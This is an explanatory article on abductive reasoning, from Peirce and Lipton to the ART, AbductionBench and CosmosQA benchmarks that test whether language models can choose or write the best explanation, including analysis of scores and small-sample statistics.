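# Abductive reasoning in commonsense question answering: how benchmarks test whether language models can infer the best explanation

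## What inference to the best explanation is

Abductive reasoning, or abduction, is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. Doctors use it to diagnose diseases from patients' symptoms, and people use it at home when they see all the lights go out and conclude that the power has failed. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the term, and philosophers still disagree about how the inference works and when to trust it. More recently, artificial intelligence researchers have begun to ask whether language models (programs that produce text by predicting what comes next) can reason this way.

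Researchers use benchmarks to test whether language models can infer the best explanation. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, so researchers can compare a model's score with those of other models or people. Many benchmarks for abduction draw on commonsense knowledge, which Kim (2022), in *Can Language Models perform Abductive Commonsense Reasoning?*, describes as the knowledge and inferences that people meet in everyday situations. The questions don't state this knowledge, such as the fact that wind scatters paper or that burglars don't tidy up, so the model has to supply it.

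A common example comes from *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the ART benchmark. Jenny cleans her house, leaves a window open a crack and goes to work. When she comes home, the house is a mess. Most people conclude that a thief pulled the window open and broke in. Another candidate, reprinted in *How well do SOTA legal reasoning models support abductive reasoning?* (2023), is that Jenny opened her window at work and the wind blew her papers everywhere, but that would explain a mess at the office rather than at home. In Kim's retelling, the alternative is that a bird flew through the house. A bird could make a mess, but few birds fit through a crack.

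### Deduction, induction and abduction

Suppose Jenny already knows that a thief got in and that the window was the only way in. She can conclude by deduction that the thief came through the window. In deduction, the premises entail the conclusion, which means that if they are true, it must be true. Now suppose she knows instead that burglars were responsible for nine out of ten ransacked houses in her town last year, and concludes that a burglar probably ransacked hers. This is induction, at least as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) uses the word, for inferences based only on statistics. In the original story, Jenny has no such statistics. She uses abduction, concluding that there was a thief because a thief would explain the mess.

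The border between induction and abduction is blurry. Someone who has seen many grey elephants and none of any other colour may infer that all elephants are grey, because this would best explain the sightings. That inference draws on explanation as well as frequencies, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts it as abduction. The philosopher Gilbert Harman went further and held that every justified generalisation from observed cases is an inference to an explanation.

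Induction and abduction share two properties that deduction lacks. Both are ampliative, meaning that the conclusion goes beyond what the premises contain. In Jenny's case, the thief appears in the conclusion but in neither observation. Both are also defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn the conclusion without any earlier premise being false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Tim and Harry, who have had a terrible row and whom somebody then sees jogging together. The best explanation seems to be that they have made up. If we then learn that they are former business partners who still have financial matters to discuss, that conclusion loses its support, even though they did quarrel and did go jogging. Logicians call this kind of inference non-monotonic because a conclusion that follows from A may not follow from A and C together, whereas in deduction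 it always does.

The answer key to an abductive question holds only for the information in the question. If one more sentence in Jenny's story mentioned a sister with three small children and a spare key, the thief might no longer be the right answer, even though the rest of the story was unchanged. Such questions are about plausibility, which is how likely a statement is given the text and everyday knowledge, when neither settles whether it is true.

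Even the thief explains the mess only if the reader adds an assumption. *How well do SOTA legal reasoning models support abductive reasoning?* points out that the hypothesis mentions "the house" and fails completely if that house is not Jenny's, which the story leaves the reader to assume. An unstated piece of everyday knowledge like this, without which a conclusion does not follow from the text, is a missing premise. One tradition in logic treats abduction as the search for a premise that would complete a proof. The same paper raises missing premises as a problem for ART, because crowdworkers wrote the candidate explanations and different people may have had different missing premises in mind when they judged what was plausible.

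### From Peirce to Lipton

Peirce's best-known statement of abduction has three steps:

1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

If C is the mess and A is the thief, Peirce's schema gives Jenny reason to suspect a thief. This conclusion is weak. Cabrera notes in *Inference to the Best Explanation* that she may have equally good reason to suspect something incompatible with a thief, since the schema doesn't compare explanations. Dellsén (2024), in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, gives the historical example of a burning object that goes out when someone puts it in a vacuum. Lavoisier's theory that burning things combine with oxygen makes this a matter of course. So does the older theory that burning things release a substance, phlogiston, into the surrounding air, because a vacuum has no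 air to receive it. The schema therefore gives reason to suspect that each theory is true, even though they contradict each other.

What Peirce thought he was describing is a matter of dispute. He called abduction the only logical operation that introduces a new idea, and this sits badly with his own schema. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* reports an objection that Harry Frankfurt made in 1958: A already appears in the second step, so whoever goes through the steps must have thought of A beforehand. Frankfurt then tried reading abduction as a filter that decides which hypotheses deserve testing. He gave that up too, on the ground that infinitely many hypotheses may account for a given fact, and a filter that lets them all through is not much use. (One can answer that accounting for a fact is cheap, and that far fewer hypotheses would explain it satisfactorily.)

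As Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Wiring the 'Why'*, Peirce described abduction in one place as forming an explanatory hypothesis and in another as choosing one. Late in life he admitted that he had more or less confused abduction with induction in almost everything he had printed before 1900. Most scholars now think that in his most influential writings he meant forming hypotheses, which happens before anyone judges them.

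Harman's 1965 paper, "The Inference to the Best Explanation", is about judging hypotheses. A thief would explain the mess, but so, usually, would several other hypotheses, and Harman holds that one must be able to reject those before the inference is justified. The premise is therefore that this hypothesis would explain the evidence better than any other would. The conclusion is that the hypothesis is true, which is much stronger than Peirce's "reason to suspect". Harman mentioned simplicity, plausibility, how much the hypothesis explains and how far it avoids being ad hoc as things that make an explanation better, but said he would not pursue the problem further.

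Later writers turned this into an argument with numbered steps. Cabrera quotes William Lycan's version: some facts need explaining; hypothesis H explains them; no available competitor explains them as well; therefore H is true. The first step is not trivial, because even a very improbable fact may need no explanation. For example, a particular person's lottery win is very improbable, but somebody had to win.

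Harman's account is about when an inference is justified, though it is easily mistaken for a description of how people think. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* describes a walker who sees footprints on a beach and infers that somebody has passed. A walker who has never heard of radioactive decay cannot have ruled out that foot-shaped patches of sand decayed, which counts against some philosophers' view that the walker's mind quickly considers and rejects a vast number of alternatives. Whether a reasoner considered any rival explanations is an empirical question, and it is just as open for a language model that answers "the thief".

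Peter Lipton's 1991 book, probably the most influential treatment since Harman's, combines the two halves in one account, in which a reasoner first generates a limited set of competing explanations and then infers the best of them. Explanatory considerations help the reasoner both think of serious candidates and choose among them. "Abductive reasoning" is a convenient term for the whole process, with "inference to the best explanation" reserved for accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do.

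Salimi and colleagues argue that research on language models inherited the old dispute over Peirce when it adopted his term "abduction". Some researchers give a model several candidate explanations and ask for the best one (explanation selection). Others ask the model to write the explanation itself (explanation generation). Both groups report their results as "abductive reasoning", so it's not surprising that one survey found abduction the easiest of the three kinds of reasoning for language models, while other studies found that models struggle with it and do well at deduction. Salimi and colleagues propose Lipton's two stages as a common framework. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models for abduction, uses this vocabulary when it lists the choice between explanations in ART as a "Stage II" task.

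### The likeliest explanation and the loveliest

The "best" explanation can mean the most probable one or the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, calls these the likeliest and the loveliest explanation. His example of a likely explanation that is not at all lovely is that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power", which is almost certainly correct but tells us almost nothing.

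Lipton argues that people use an explanation's loveliness as a guide to its likeliness. They notice that it covers many facts, gives a mechanism, or is precise, and they take these qualities as signs that it is true. He thinks the theory would be trivial if it said only that scientists infer the likeliest explanation. That would be like saying that great chefs prepare the tastiest meals, which doesn't explain how they do it.

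The two can come apart, and some invented numbers show how. Given everything Jenny knows, let the probability that a burglar made the mess be 0.60, and the probability that her son had friends round be 0.25, with 0.15 left for everything else. Now fill in the burglar's story. He had seen a jewellery box from the street, forced the window and emptied the bedroom drawers in search of the key. If there was a burglar, say there is a 0.30 chance that all of this is right. Then:

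P(burglar and details) = P(burglar) × P(details, if burglar) = 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18

The detailed story gives Jenny more understanding because it accounts for the wide-open window and for the bedroom being worse than the kitchen. But it is much less probable than the bare claim that there was a burglar. Adding details can never make a story more probable, since each one could be false. In this case, the detailed story is even less probable than the party. If a question offered only the detailed burglary and the bare party, the party would be the likeliest answer and the burglary would arguably be the loveliest.

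Bas van Fraassen, the best-known critic of inference to the best explanation, based a general objection on this point. He argued that a theory must be more informative to explain more, and that a more informative theory cannot be more likely to be true, so explanatory merit cannot be a mark of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the claim about likelihood is obvious only when one theory extends the other, as the detailed burglary extends the bare one. It doesn't settle contests between rivals such as the burglary and the party, where the fuller story can be the more probable one. If the 0.30 had been 0.90, the detailed burglary would have won by 0.54 to 0.25.

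Probability theory can also find room for explanation. By Bayes's theorem, comparing two hypotheses in the light of some evidence comes down to comparing

P(E | H₁) × P(H₁) with P(E | H₂) × P(H₂),

where P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence came in and P(E | H) is how strongly the hypothesis would lead one to expect that evidence. Dellsén describes a proposal on which virtues such as simplicity bear on P(H) and explanatory power bears on P(E | H). Jenny's rejected candidates fail at different points. Wind at the office gives no reason to expect a mess at home, so P(E | H) is low. A bird in the house might well lead to a mess, but with the window open only a crack P(H) is low. Bhagavatula and colleagues define the right answer in ART as the hypothesis that is most probable given the observations, so they test for the likeliest explanation. That leaves open whether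 loveliness has anything to do with how a model, or a person, arrives at it.

### The best of a bad lot

A more troublesome objection, which van Fraassen raised in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), is that people can only compare the hypotheses somebody has thought of. If the true one is not among them, even a perfect comparison will pick out "the best of a bad lot". Believing a hypothesis means at least thinking it more likely true than not. So anyone who infers that the best hypothesis in the set is true must already believe that the truth is probably in the set, and the comparison doesn't support that belief.

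In response to the objection that we often have to choose among the hypotheses we have, van Fraassen argued that circumstances can force people to act on the best option but not to believe that it is a good one. A walker who must either jump a crevasse or freeze overnight will jump, but her jump does not show that she expected to make it. Similarly, if a princess must open one of N doors, with tigers behind all but one, her choice shows only that she gave that door at least a 1/N chance of leading to freedom. If there might be a tiger behind every door, her choice does not show even that.

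Like the princess, a model answering a multiple-choice question must choose from the options it is given. If it picks the thief over the bird, its choice shows only that it ranked the thief at least as high as the bird. It would make the same choice whether it gave the two explanations probabilities of 0.60 and 0.01 or of 0.02 and 0.01. ART offers only two explanations per question, which Bhagavatula and colleagues call a simplifying assumption because any situation has a massive number of possible explanations. The question writer has also done part of the inference by making sure that the options include a reasonable explanation.

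One possible solution is to add "none of the above" to the candidates, so that the list must contain the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds that this seldom helps, because "none of the above" explains nothing in particular and has no clear consequences to check. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, makes a similar point against an argument of Lipton's, using a burglary much like Jenny's. The hypothesis that someone broke in explains the broken lock and the overturned furniture, while its denial explains neither, so the break-in wins. But any hypothesis that would explain these things, however implausible, beats its own denial in the same way.

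The main reply is to change the rule. Lipton holds that one should infer the best available explanation only when it is also "sufficiently good", and Alan Musgrave proposed much the same condition. This removes the worst cases, since a reasoner with only poor candidates should then infer none of them, but there is no settled criterion for "good enough". Some experimental evidence suggests that people follow a rule of this sort in at least some contexts. Theo Kuipers instead weakened the conclusion, so that if one hypothesis explains the evidence better than its rivals, one should infer only that it is closer to the truth than they are.

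Other defenders leave the rule unchanged and argue that background knowledge keeps most foolish hypotheses from coming up. Cabrera finds this plausible but admits that background knowledge can mislead. For example, physicists resisted Einstein's hypothesis of light particles for about twenty years because their background knowledge implied that light was a wave. Dellsén concludes that every reply he examines that leaves the rule unchanged fails, and that its defenders would do better to revise it. The "good enough" condition seems the right kind of revision, but a forced choice between two explanations leaves it out because the model cannot reject both.

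### Guessing, chains of thought and majority votes

A forced choice also means that a model can be right by luck. Random guessing gets, on average, 50% of questions right with two options and 25% with four. In ART, where each question has two options, Bhagavatula and colleagues measured the guessing score at 50.4%. Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare without accounting for guessing. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest among n options, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/n. A score of 60% then corresponds to knowing 20% of the answers with two options and about 47% with four.

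Researchers often have a model write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. On Jenny's question, the model might write that the window was open, that a person could pull it wider but a bird could not, and that burglars leave a mess, and then choose the thief. A model usually picks its words with some randomness, so the same question can produce different chains and different answers. In a method called self-consistency, the researcher samples several chains and takes the most common answer. If seven chains out of ten end with the thief and three with the bird, the answer is the thief. The vote can correct occasional mistakes, but it only counts how often the model reaches each answer. If all ten chains choose between the same two poor explanations, the vote will still select a poor one.

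## Choosing between two explanations: the ART dataset

Jenny's story is an example of the questions in ART (Abductive Reasoning in narrative Text), which tests abduction more directly than most benchmarks. Each question gives two observations, in chronological order, and two hypotheses about what happened in between. The model picks the hypothesis that better connects them. Bhagavatula and colleagues named this task abductive natural language inference, after an older task, natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one sentence entails another. They also used the same stories for a second task, in which the model writes the explanation itself.

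*CEDAR-GRPO* reprints an ART question in which Brad gazes into a fountain downtown and later walks away whistling happily. The two possible explanations are that he made a wish on a shooting star or that he made a wish with a penny.

The right answer is the penny. Choosing it requires knowing that people throw coins into fountains and make wishes, which the question doesn't mention. Another clue is that Brad was looking down at the water, whereas people look up to see shooting stars. One model in the *CEDAR-GRPO* experiments chose the star. Its explanation was that fountain water works like a mirror and tall buildings hide the sky downtown, so Brad must have seen the star's reflection. All of this could be true, but nothing in the question suggests it, and an explanation that requires all of it is much less probable than one in which a man throws a penny into a fountain.

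### The probabilities behind the choice

Bhagavatula and colleagues put the choice in terms of probability. If O₁ and O₂ are the two observations, the right answer is

h* = argmax P(h | O₁, O₂),

which means the hypothesis h that is most probable given both observations. Bayes's theorem breaks this probability into parts. If we treat O₁ as known throughout,

P(h | O₁, O₂) = P(O₂ | h, O₁) × P(h | O₁) / P(O₂ | O₁).

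The term after the division sign doesn't involve h, so it is the same for both hypotheses and can't affect which one wins. Dropping it leaves

P(h | O₁, O₂) ∝ P(O₂ | h, O₁) × P(h | O₁),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". P(h | O₁) is how likely the hypothesis is after the first observation alone. P(O₂ | h, O₁) is how strongly the first observation and the hypothesis together would lead one to expect the second.

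To apply this to Brad with invented numbers, suppose that one in ten people who gaze into a downtown fountain makes a wish with a penny, and one in ten thousand makes a wish on a shooting star. Suppose also that the chance of happy whistling is 0.4 after the star and 0.2 after the penny, because a shooting star is a rare treat. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for the penny and 0.4 × 0.0001 = 0.00004 for the star. The star would explain the whistling better, but the penny is 500 times more probable.

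The star hypothesis fails because it is unlikely after the first observation. Others, such as the wind in Jenny's office, fail because they are unlikely to lead to the second. Bhagavatula and colleagues had online crowdworkers mark where, if anywhere, the wrong hypothesis made the story incoherent in 1,000 test questions. They judged it unlikely to follow the first observation in 32.5% of the questions and unlikely to lead to the second in 45.3%. In the remaining 22.2%, the wrong hypothesis made a coherent story that was only less plausible than the right one.

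### Models that ignore part of the story

To find out how much of the story a model needs, Bhagavatula and colleagues trained several versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They built a simplifying assumption about the formula into each version by controlling which sentences it received or could process together.

The hypothesis-only version assumes that the hypothesis is independent of both observations. It chooses between the penny and the star without using the fountain or the whistling, so it can only pick the hypothesis that is more probable in general. Two other versions use the hypotheses and one observation, either the first or the second.

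The linear chain model uses both observations but assumes that, given the hypothesis, the second is independent of the first, so P(O₂ | h, O₁) simplifies to P(O₂ | h). One network scores how well the hypothesis fits the first observation, another scores how well it fits the second, and the model adds the two scores. The fully connected model does not assume this independence and processes the hypothesis and both observations together.

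Bhagavatula and colleagues explain the difference with a shopper called Carl, who goes to a store desperate for flour tortillas and leaves very frustrated. Either the cashier was rude, or the store had corn tortillas but no flour ones. Suppose that each event has a 0.02 chance of happening on a given visit. A rude cashier might frustrate half of all customers, but perhaps one customer in twenty would care about the tortillas. The linear chain therefore prefers the cashier:

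- Rude cashier: 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.010
- No flour tortillas: 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001

However, Carl isn't just any customer. For someone who came in desperate for flour tortillas, the chance of frustration might be 0.8 rather than 0.05. The fully connected model can use this, which raises the second product to 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016, and the tortillas win. (These numbers are invented too.)

The models' accuracy on ART's test questions, averaged over five training runs, was as follows.

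| Version of BERT | What it takes into account | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis only | The hypotheses alone | 59.5% |
| First observation only | The hypotheses and the beginning | 63.5% |
| Second observation only | The hypotheses and the ending | 66.6% |
| Linear chain | Both observations, separately | 68.9% |
| Fully connected | Both observations, together | 68.6% |

Even the hypothesis-only version beat guessing by about nine points, so the wording of the hypotheses contains some clues to the answer. The ending helped more than the beginning. The last two rows are surprising because Carl's example suggests that the fully connected model should win clearly, and it doesn't. (The paper's text attributes the 68.9% to the fully connected model, but its results table lists that score for the linear chain. Either way, the difference between the two is smaller than the variation between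 training runs.) The fully connected model probably has no clear lead because of how Bhagavatula and colleagues selected the questions.

### Writing the hypotheses

The stories come from ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence everyday stories. According to *Back to the Future* (2020), ART uses a story's first sentence as the first observation and its last sentence as the second. It leaves out the three middle sentences, so the answer key doesn't depend on what the original writer said happened.

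Crowdworkers wrote new middle sentences in two rounds. In the first round, five workers each wrote a probable sentence to go between a given pair of observations. The instructions asked for fewer than ten words, simple enough for a child, with no extraneous information. In the second round, three workers each changed the middle sentence of a completed story to make the story unlikely or inconsistent. They could change at most four or five words (the paper gives both limits) and had to stay on the story's subject, so they could add a diagnosis to a story about doctors but not aliens.

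The small edits help keep the wrong hypotheses similar in style to the right ones. Wrong hypotheses written from scratch might have been longer, odder or more negative, and a model could have learned to spot them without using the story. In the test set, right hypotheses average 8.54 words and wrong ones 8.53. Brad's two hypotheses are the same up to "made a wish", so a model can't tell them apart by style.

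The resulting pool had about four plausible and nine implausible hypotheses for each pair of observations in the training set. Matching each plausible hypothesis with each implausible one allows about 36 different questions for each pair of observations, some much easier than others.

### Adversarial filtering

Even careful crowdworkers leave patterns. They may reach for the same few words when they want to spoil a story, and a model that has seen thousands of examples will learn those words. Bhagavatula and colleagues therefore used a procedure called adversarial filtering, in which a model plays the opponent and the procedure looks for questions that this opponent gets wrong. Their opponent was the fully connected version of BERT. Each round goes like this:

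1. Split the questions at random into two parts.
2. Train BERT on the first part.
3. Have BERT score both hypotheses in every question of the second part. The margin, δ, is the plausible hypothesis's score minus the implausible one's.
4. If δ is negative, BERT has got the question wrong, so keep the question as it is.
5. If BERT has got it right, then with probability t look in the pool for another plausible and implausible hypothesis for the same observations, with a smaller δ, and swap them in.
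6. Put the two parts back together and start the next round with a newly trained BERT.

The random split means that BERT never scores a question it has just trained on. The probability t starts at 1 and falls towards 0.2, so that later rounds change fewer questions. It stays above 0.97 for the first half of the 50 rounds, passes 0.6 about three quarters of the way through and ends near 0.22. Only ART's development and test sets are filtered, while the training set keeps all the hypotheses.

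The filter cut BERT's accuracy from 88% to below 70%. Bhagavatula and colleagues also made a version of the dataset filtered against GPT, an early OpenAI model. On that version, GPT's accuracy fell from 80% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, while BERT scored 72.0%. On the version filtered against BERT, GPT scored 63.1%. The filter lowers accuracy most for the model it is run against, but it also makes the questions harder for the other model. This is some evidence that the filter removes patterns that many models use.

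It also explains why the fully connected model loses its advantage on ART. On the questions filtered with GPT, that model beat the linear chain by 72.0% to 65.3%, as one would expect if Carl-like questions are common. The advantage disappears on ART because the filter kept questions that the fully connected model had got wrong. Some of the advantage may remain where the wrong hypothesis also made a coherent story. On those questions the fully connected model scored 62.5% and the linear chain 58.5%, but this is a difference of only about nine questions out of 222.

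The filter selects questions that BERT gets wrong, regardless of the reason. Some may have no giveaway words and require a real comparison of the hypotheses, as the designers intended. In others, the "implausible" hypothesis may be about as good as the plausible one, so BERT's choice is reasonable. The 22.2% of questions with a coherent wrong hypothesis may include some of the latter, and for those a score measures agreement with the crowdworkers as much as skill at explanation.

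### The gap in 2020

When Bhagavatula and colleagues presented ART in 2020, the best model scored 68.9%, far below the human score of 91.4%. The gap looks wider after correcting for guessing. With two options per question, these scores correspond to answering about 38% and 83% of the questions without guessing.

The human score of 91.4% comes from a majority vote of several crowdworkers on each question. A majority usually does better than a typical member, so an average person working alone would probably score lower. Unlike the models, the crowdworkers could also answer "None of the above" if neither hypothesis seemed plausible.

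Skill at entailment helped little on ART. Bhagavatula and colleagues retrained a model that had scored 88.9% on a standard entailment test, and it scored only 58.8% on ART. More training data of the same kind also seemed unlikely to help, since BERT's accuracy stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. BERT did best on questions with emotional words (72.6%) and worst on those involving numbers (56.8%), although the result for numbers comes from just 44 questions.

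Training on ART improved scores on some other tests. BERT's score on a set of hard pronoun questions, which ask what a word like "he" or "it" refers to, rose from 72.5% to 86.0% when it was trained on ART first. The gain was largest on tests with few training examples of their own, and the score fell slightly on one test that had many.

### Current models and AbductionBench

The gap has since mostly closed. For their survey *Wiring the 'Why'*, Salimi and colleagues gave 500 ART questions to eleven models, which had to answer only "1" or "2". Scores rose with model size. Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models, scored 65.8% with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training) and 83.6% with 72 billion. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the much newer GPT-5.4, tied for the highest score at 87.2%. In *CEDAR-GRPO*, training four small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on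 other abductive tasks raised their scores on 400 ART questions from between 65% and 74% to between 72% and 80%.

Later the same year, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *AbductionBench*, ran a much broader test. AbductionBench brings together 27 existing datasets from ten domains, including everyday stories, detective puzzles, medical diagnosis and computer failures. Some ask a model to select an explanation, some ask it to generate one, and a few, including ART, come in both forms. The datasets also differ in how the evidence arrives:

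- In 21 static datasets, the model gets all the evidence at the start.
- In five interactive datasets, it asks questions or takes actions to find out more.
- In one passive dataset, the evidence arrives bit by bit in a fixed order, and the model can revise its answer after each turn.

The team tested eight language models on 50 questions or cases from each dataset. Each model answered every static question three times with a prompt asking for a direct answer and three times with a prompt asking it to write out a chain of thought first. Interactive and passive cases cost more to run, so each model went through them only once, without a written chain of thought.

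For multiple-choice questions, a program checks the answer against the key. For most written explanations, another language model judges whether the answer gives the same explanation as the key. This judge also checks the chains of thought step by step, recording, for example, how much of the evidence a chain uses and whether it compares the hypotheses. Salimi and colleagues treat these chains as text that may or may not match the tested model's internal process.

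On ART's two-way choice, the scores were:

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 94.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 91.3% | 92.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 88.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 82.0% | 88.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 71.3% | 87.3% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 70.0% | 78.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 65.3% | 74.7% |

The four larger models, at the top of the table, score between 88% and 94%, about the same as the human vote. Writing out a chain of thought makes little difference to three of them, but all four smaller models gain from it, and Qwen-3.5-4B gains 16 points. A commercial system called Jev, which returns a choice with probabilities and writes no text, scores 86.7%. Choosing between two short explanations no longer seems to require much visible reasoning.

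Having to pick exactly one hypothesis makes the task easier, however. AbductionBench also has a version in which the model may select more than one hypothesis and gets credit only for exactly the right selection. In this version, the eight models' average score on ART drops from 84.4% to 75.0%. Besides ranking the hypotheses, the model has to decide whether each one is good enough to accept, much as Lipton and Musgrave's condition requires. Not every lost point is a mistake, though, because accepting both hypotheses is defensible if the wrong one also makes a coherent story.

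AbductionBench lists four limits. The researchers read samples of the judge model's verdicts and improved its instructions, but they didn't systematically measure its accuracy. The paper tests only eight models. Few interactive and passive datasets are available, and scores on those datasets are subject to chance because each case was run only once. The judge doesn't affect the ART scores above, since a program can check an answer of "1" or "2". But the paper mentions a problem that does affect the ART scores, which is that the Qwen models, especially the small ones, often failed to follow the chain-of-thought instructions, and the scores count only the runs they completed. Part of Qwen-3.5-4B's 16-point gain may therefore come from leaving out its failures.

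### What 50 questions can resolve

With 50 questions, each one is worth two percentage points. The whole range from 88% to 94% is a matter of three questions.

Asking every question three times does little to change this, because it only shows how much a model's answers vary on the same questions. The margins of error in AbductionBench's main table measure only that variation. Qwen-3.5-27B, for example, got 45 of the 50 questions right each time, so its direct score is 90.0% with a margin of 0.0. It could easily have scored 86% or 96% on a different set of 50 questions.

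The usual way to estimate that second kind of uncertainty relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this works for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but usually makes the error bars much too small when there are fewer than a few hundred. It can also give absurd results, such as a 95% range with an upper end of 100.6% for 47 right answers out of 50.

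The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that AbductionBench uses in some of its figures, never goes above 100%. For 47 out of 50, it is 84% to 98%, and for 44 out of 50, it is 76% to 94%. These ranges overlap heavily, and both contain the human score of 91.4%. Fifty questions are therefore too few to tell which of the four larger models is best, or whether any of them is better or worse than people.

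Because all the models answered the same questions, we can compare two models more precisely by looking only at the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. Suppose Gemini-3.8-Flash got three questions right that GPT-5.6-Luna got wrong, and they agreed on the other 47. If the two were equally good, each of the three questions would be equally likely to favor either model, and all three would favor the same model 25% of the time (2 × ½³ = 0.25), so this result would be no reason to think that one model is better. For the probability to fall below the customary 5%, the models must differ on at least six questions, all favoring the same model (2 × ½⁶ ≈ 0.03). A single run of 50 questions therefore can't establish a difference smaller than 12 points.

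Larger differences are clear. Qwen-3.5-2B's direct score of 65.3% has an interval of about 51% to 77%, well below Gemini-3.8-Flash's interval. Progress since 2020 is also clear, because even the larger models' lowest score, 88%, has an interval entirely above BERT's 68.9%.

The survey's 500 questions give a more precise measurement. GPT-5.4 scored 87.2%, with a range of about 84% to 90%, which puts it slightly below the human vote. The two tests used different models and instructions, so their results don't contradict each other, and good current models seem to be within a few points of people on this task. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between a true 88% and a true 94% at the 5% level would take roughly 350 questions per model, and ART's test set has 3,059.

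## CosmosQA: causes and effects left unstated in everyday stories

ART's questions are always about what happened between two sentences. CosmosQA gives the model a paragraph from a personal blog, averaging about 70 words, and a question about something the blogger left unsaid, such as why something happened, what will happen next, or what would have happened if things had gone differently. Huang, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), who introduced the dataset in *COSMOS QA*, call this "reading between the lines". The dataset has about 35,600 questions, each with four possible answers.

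### A question about getting dressed

One blogger finds it humbling to depend on somebody else for getting dressed each day, right down to the shoes and the hair. Small chores all take "an unprecedented amount of effort", and the blogger has come to appreciate Dan even more. But the blogger isn't dying, and doesn't want to let this spoil five days with visiting friends. The question asks for a possible reason why the writer needed this help. The options are:

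- A: A dislike of making the effort.
- B: A physical disability.
- C: A lack of skill with hair.
- D: None of the above.

The right answer is B, although the paragraph never mentions a disability. The missing premise is that a physical disability can stop an adult from getting dressed without help. Given that premise, we would expect the help with shoes and hair, the effort and the gratitude to Dan.

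The other explanations are weaker. Being bad at doing hair doesn't explain why someone would get help with shoes. Someone who dislikes effort might hand over the whole job, but very few adults go that far, and one who did would be unlikely to find it humbling.

B is right because it is close enough and the other options are poor, but a better explanation is possible. "Unprecedented" suggests that the trouble is new, so a recent injury would fit better than a lifelong disability. If one of the options had been that the writer had just broken both wrists, many people would have preferred it.

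One more sentence could change the answer. Suppose the blogger had added, "We've been filming since Monday, and nobody can get into a Tudor gown and wig alone." The costume would explain why the blogger needs help dressing and why everything takes effort. The original sentences could all still be true, but readers would no longer need the disability to explain them, and the right answer would be D.

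### From blogs to questions

The passages in CosmosQA come from a collection of more than 1.6 million blog entries about everyday personal events. Huang and colleagues used BERT to estimate how well each sentence followed from the one before, and cut the entries into passages of 30 to 150 words. They took one passage at random from each blog.

Crowdworkers wrote up to two questions about each passage. They could choose their own subjects, but the instructions suggested four: the causes of events, their effects, facts about people or things, and what would happen if some event did or didn't take place. For each question, a worker wrote one or two right answers and three wrong ones. A question with two right answers went into the dataset twice, with the same wrong answers each time.

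A model can often answer a reading question by matching words in the answer options to words in the passage. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues advised the workers to use few words from the passage in right answers and as many as possible in wrong ones. They also asked for answers of similar length and style. In the test set, right answers average 9.7 words and wrong ones 9.1, a slightly larger difference than in ART.

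Three workers then tried to answer each question and judged whether it made sense, whether it required common sense and whether they could have answered it without the passage. A question passed if at least two of them chose the intended answer and all three found the material satisfactory. This left 33,219 questions. For the development and test sets, Huang and colleagues used only questions by the workers who had written the best ones.

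### When no answer is good enough

The workers found another 2,369 questions too easy. At least two workers answered each of these correctly, but at least one reported that it required no common sense or that the passage was unnecessary. Huang and colleagues kept these questions but replaced the right answer with "None of the above", which became the new right answer.

If that option had appeared only in these questions, a model would soon have learned to pick it every time. So Huang and colleagues also put it into 70% of the other questions, in place of a wrong answer. To choose which wrong answer to replace, they had three versions of BERT score how well each wrong answer followed the passage and question together, the passage alone, and the question alone, then removed the one with the lowest total. This works out to about 25,600 questions that include "None of the above", and it is the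 right answer in about 9% of them.

In ART, a model only has to rank the explanations. In CosmosQA, it must also judge whether the best one is good enough, which partly answers the "best of a bad lot" objection. Suppose a model gives the three explanations of the dressing problem probabilities of 0.05, 0.60 and 0.02 (invented numbers). The disability is by far the most likely. After the sentence about filming, the probabilities might be 0.01, 0.04 and 0.01. The disability is still the most likely of the three, but explanations not listed have a combined probability of 0.94, so the model should choose "None of the above".

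This suggests choosing "None of the above" whenever the probability left over is greater than that of the best explanation. But this rule often disagrees with the answer key. In another passage, a blogger cleans out two kitchen cupboards and throws away a lot of old food. Most of it had come from Dustin's great-aunt's pantry the year before, and his parents like to drop off boxes of food. According to the key, the blogger most likely cleaned the cupboards to make room for more food that was coming.

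That is plausible, but so is the idea that the food had gone off, which isn't among the options. If the need for room has a probability of 0.3 and the two wrong answers have 0.05 each, the remaining 0.6 belongs to reasons that nobody listed. The rule would then select "None of the above", which is wrong. A model therefore has to learn roughly how good an explanation the crowdworkers expected, which no definition specifies. Lipton's requirement that an explanation be "sufficiently good" doesn't specify it either.

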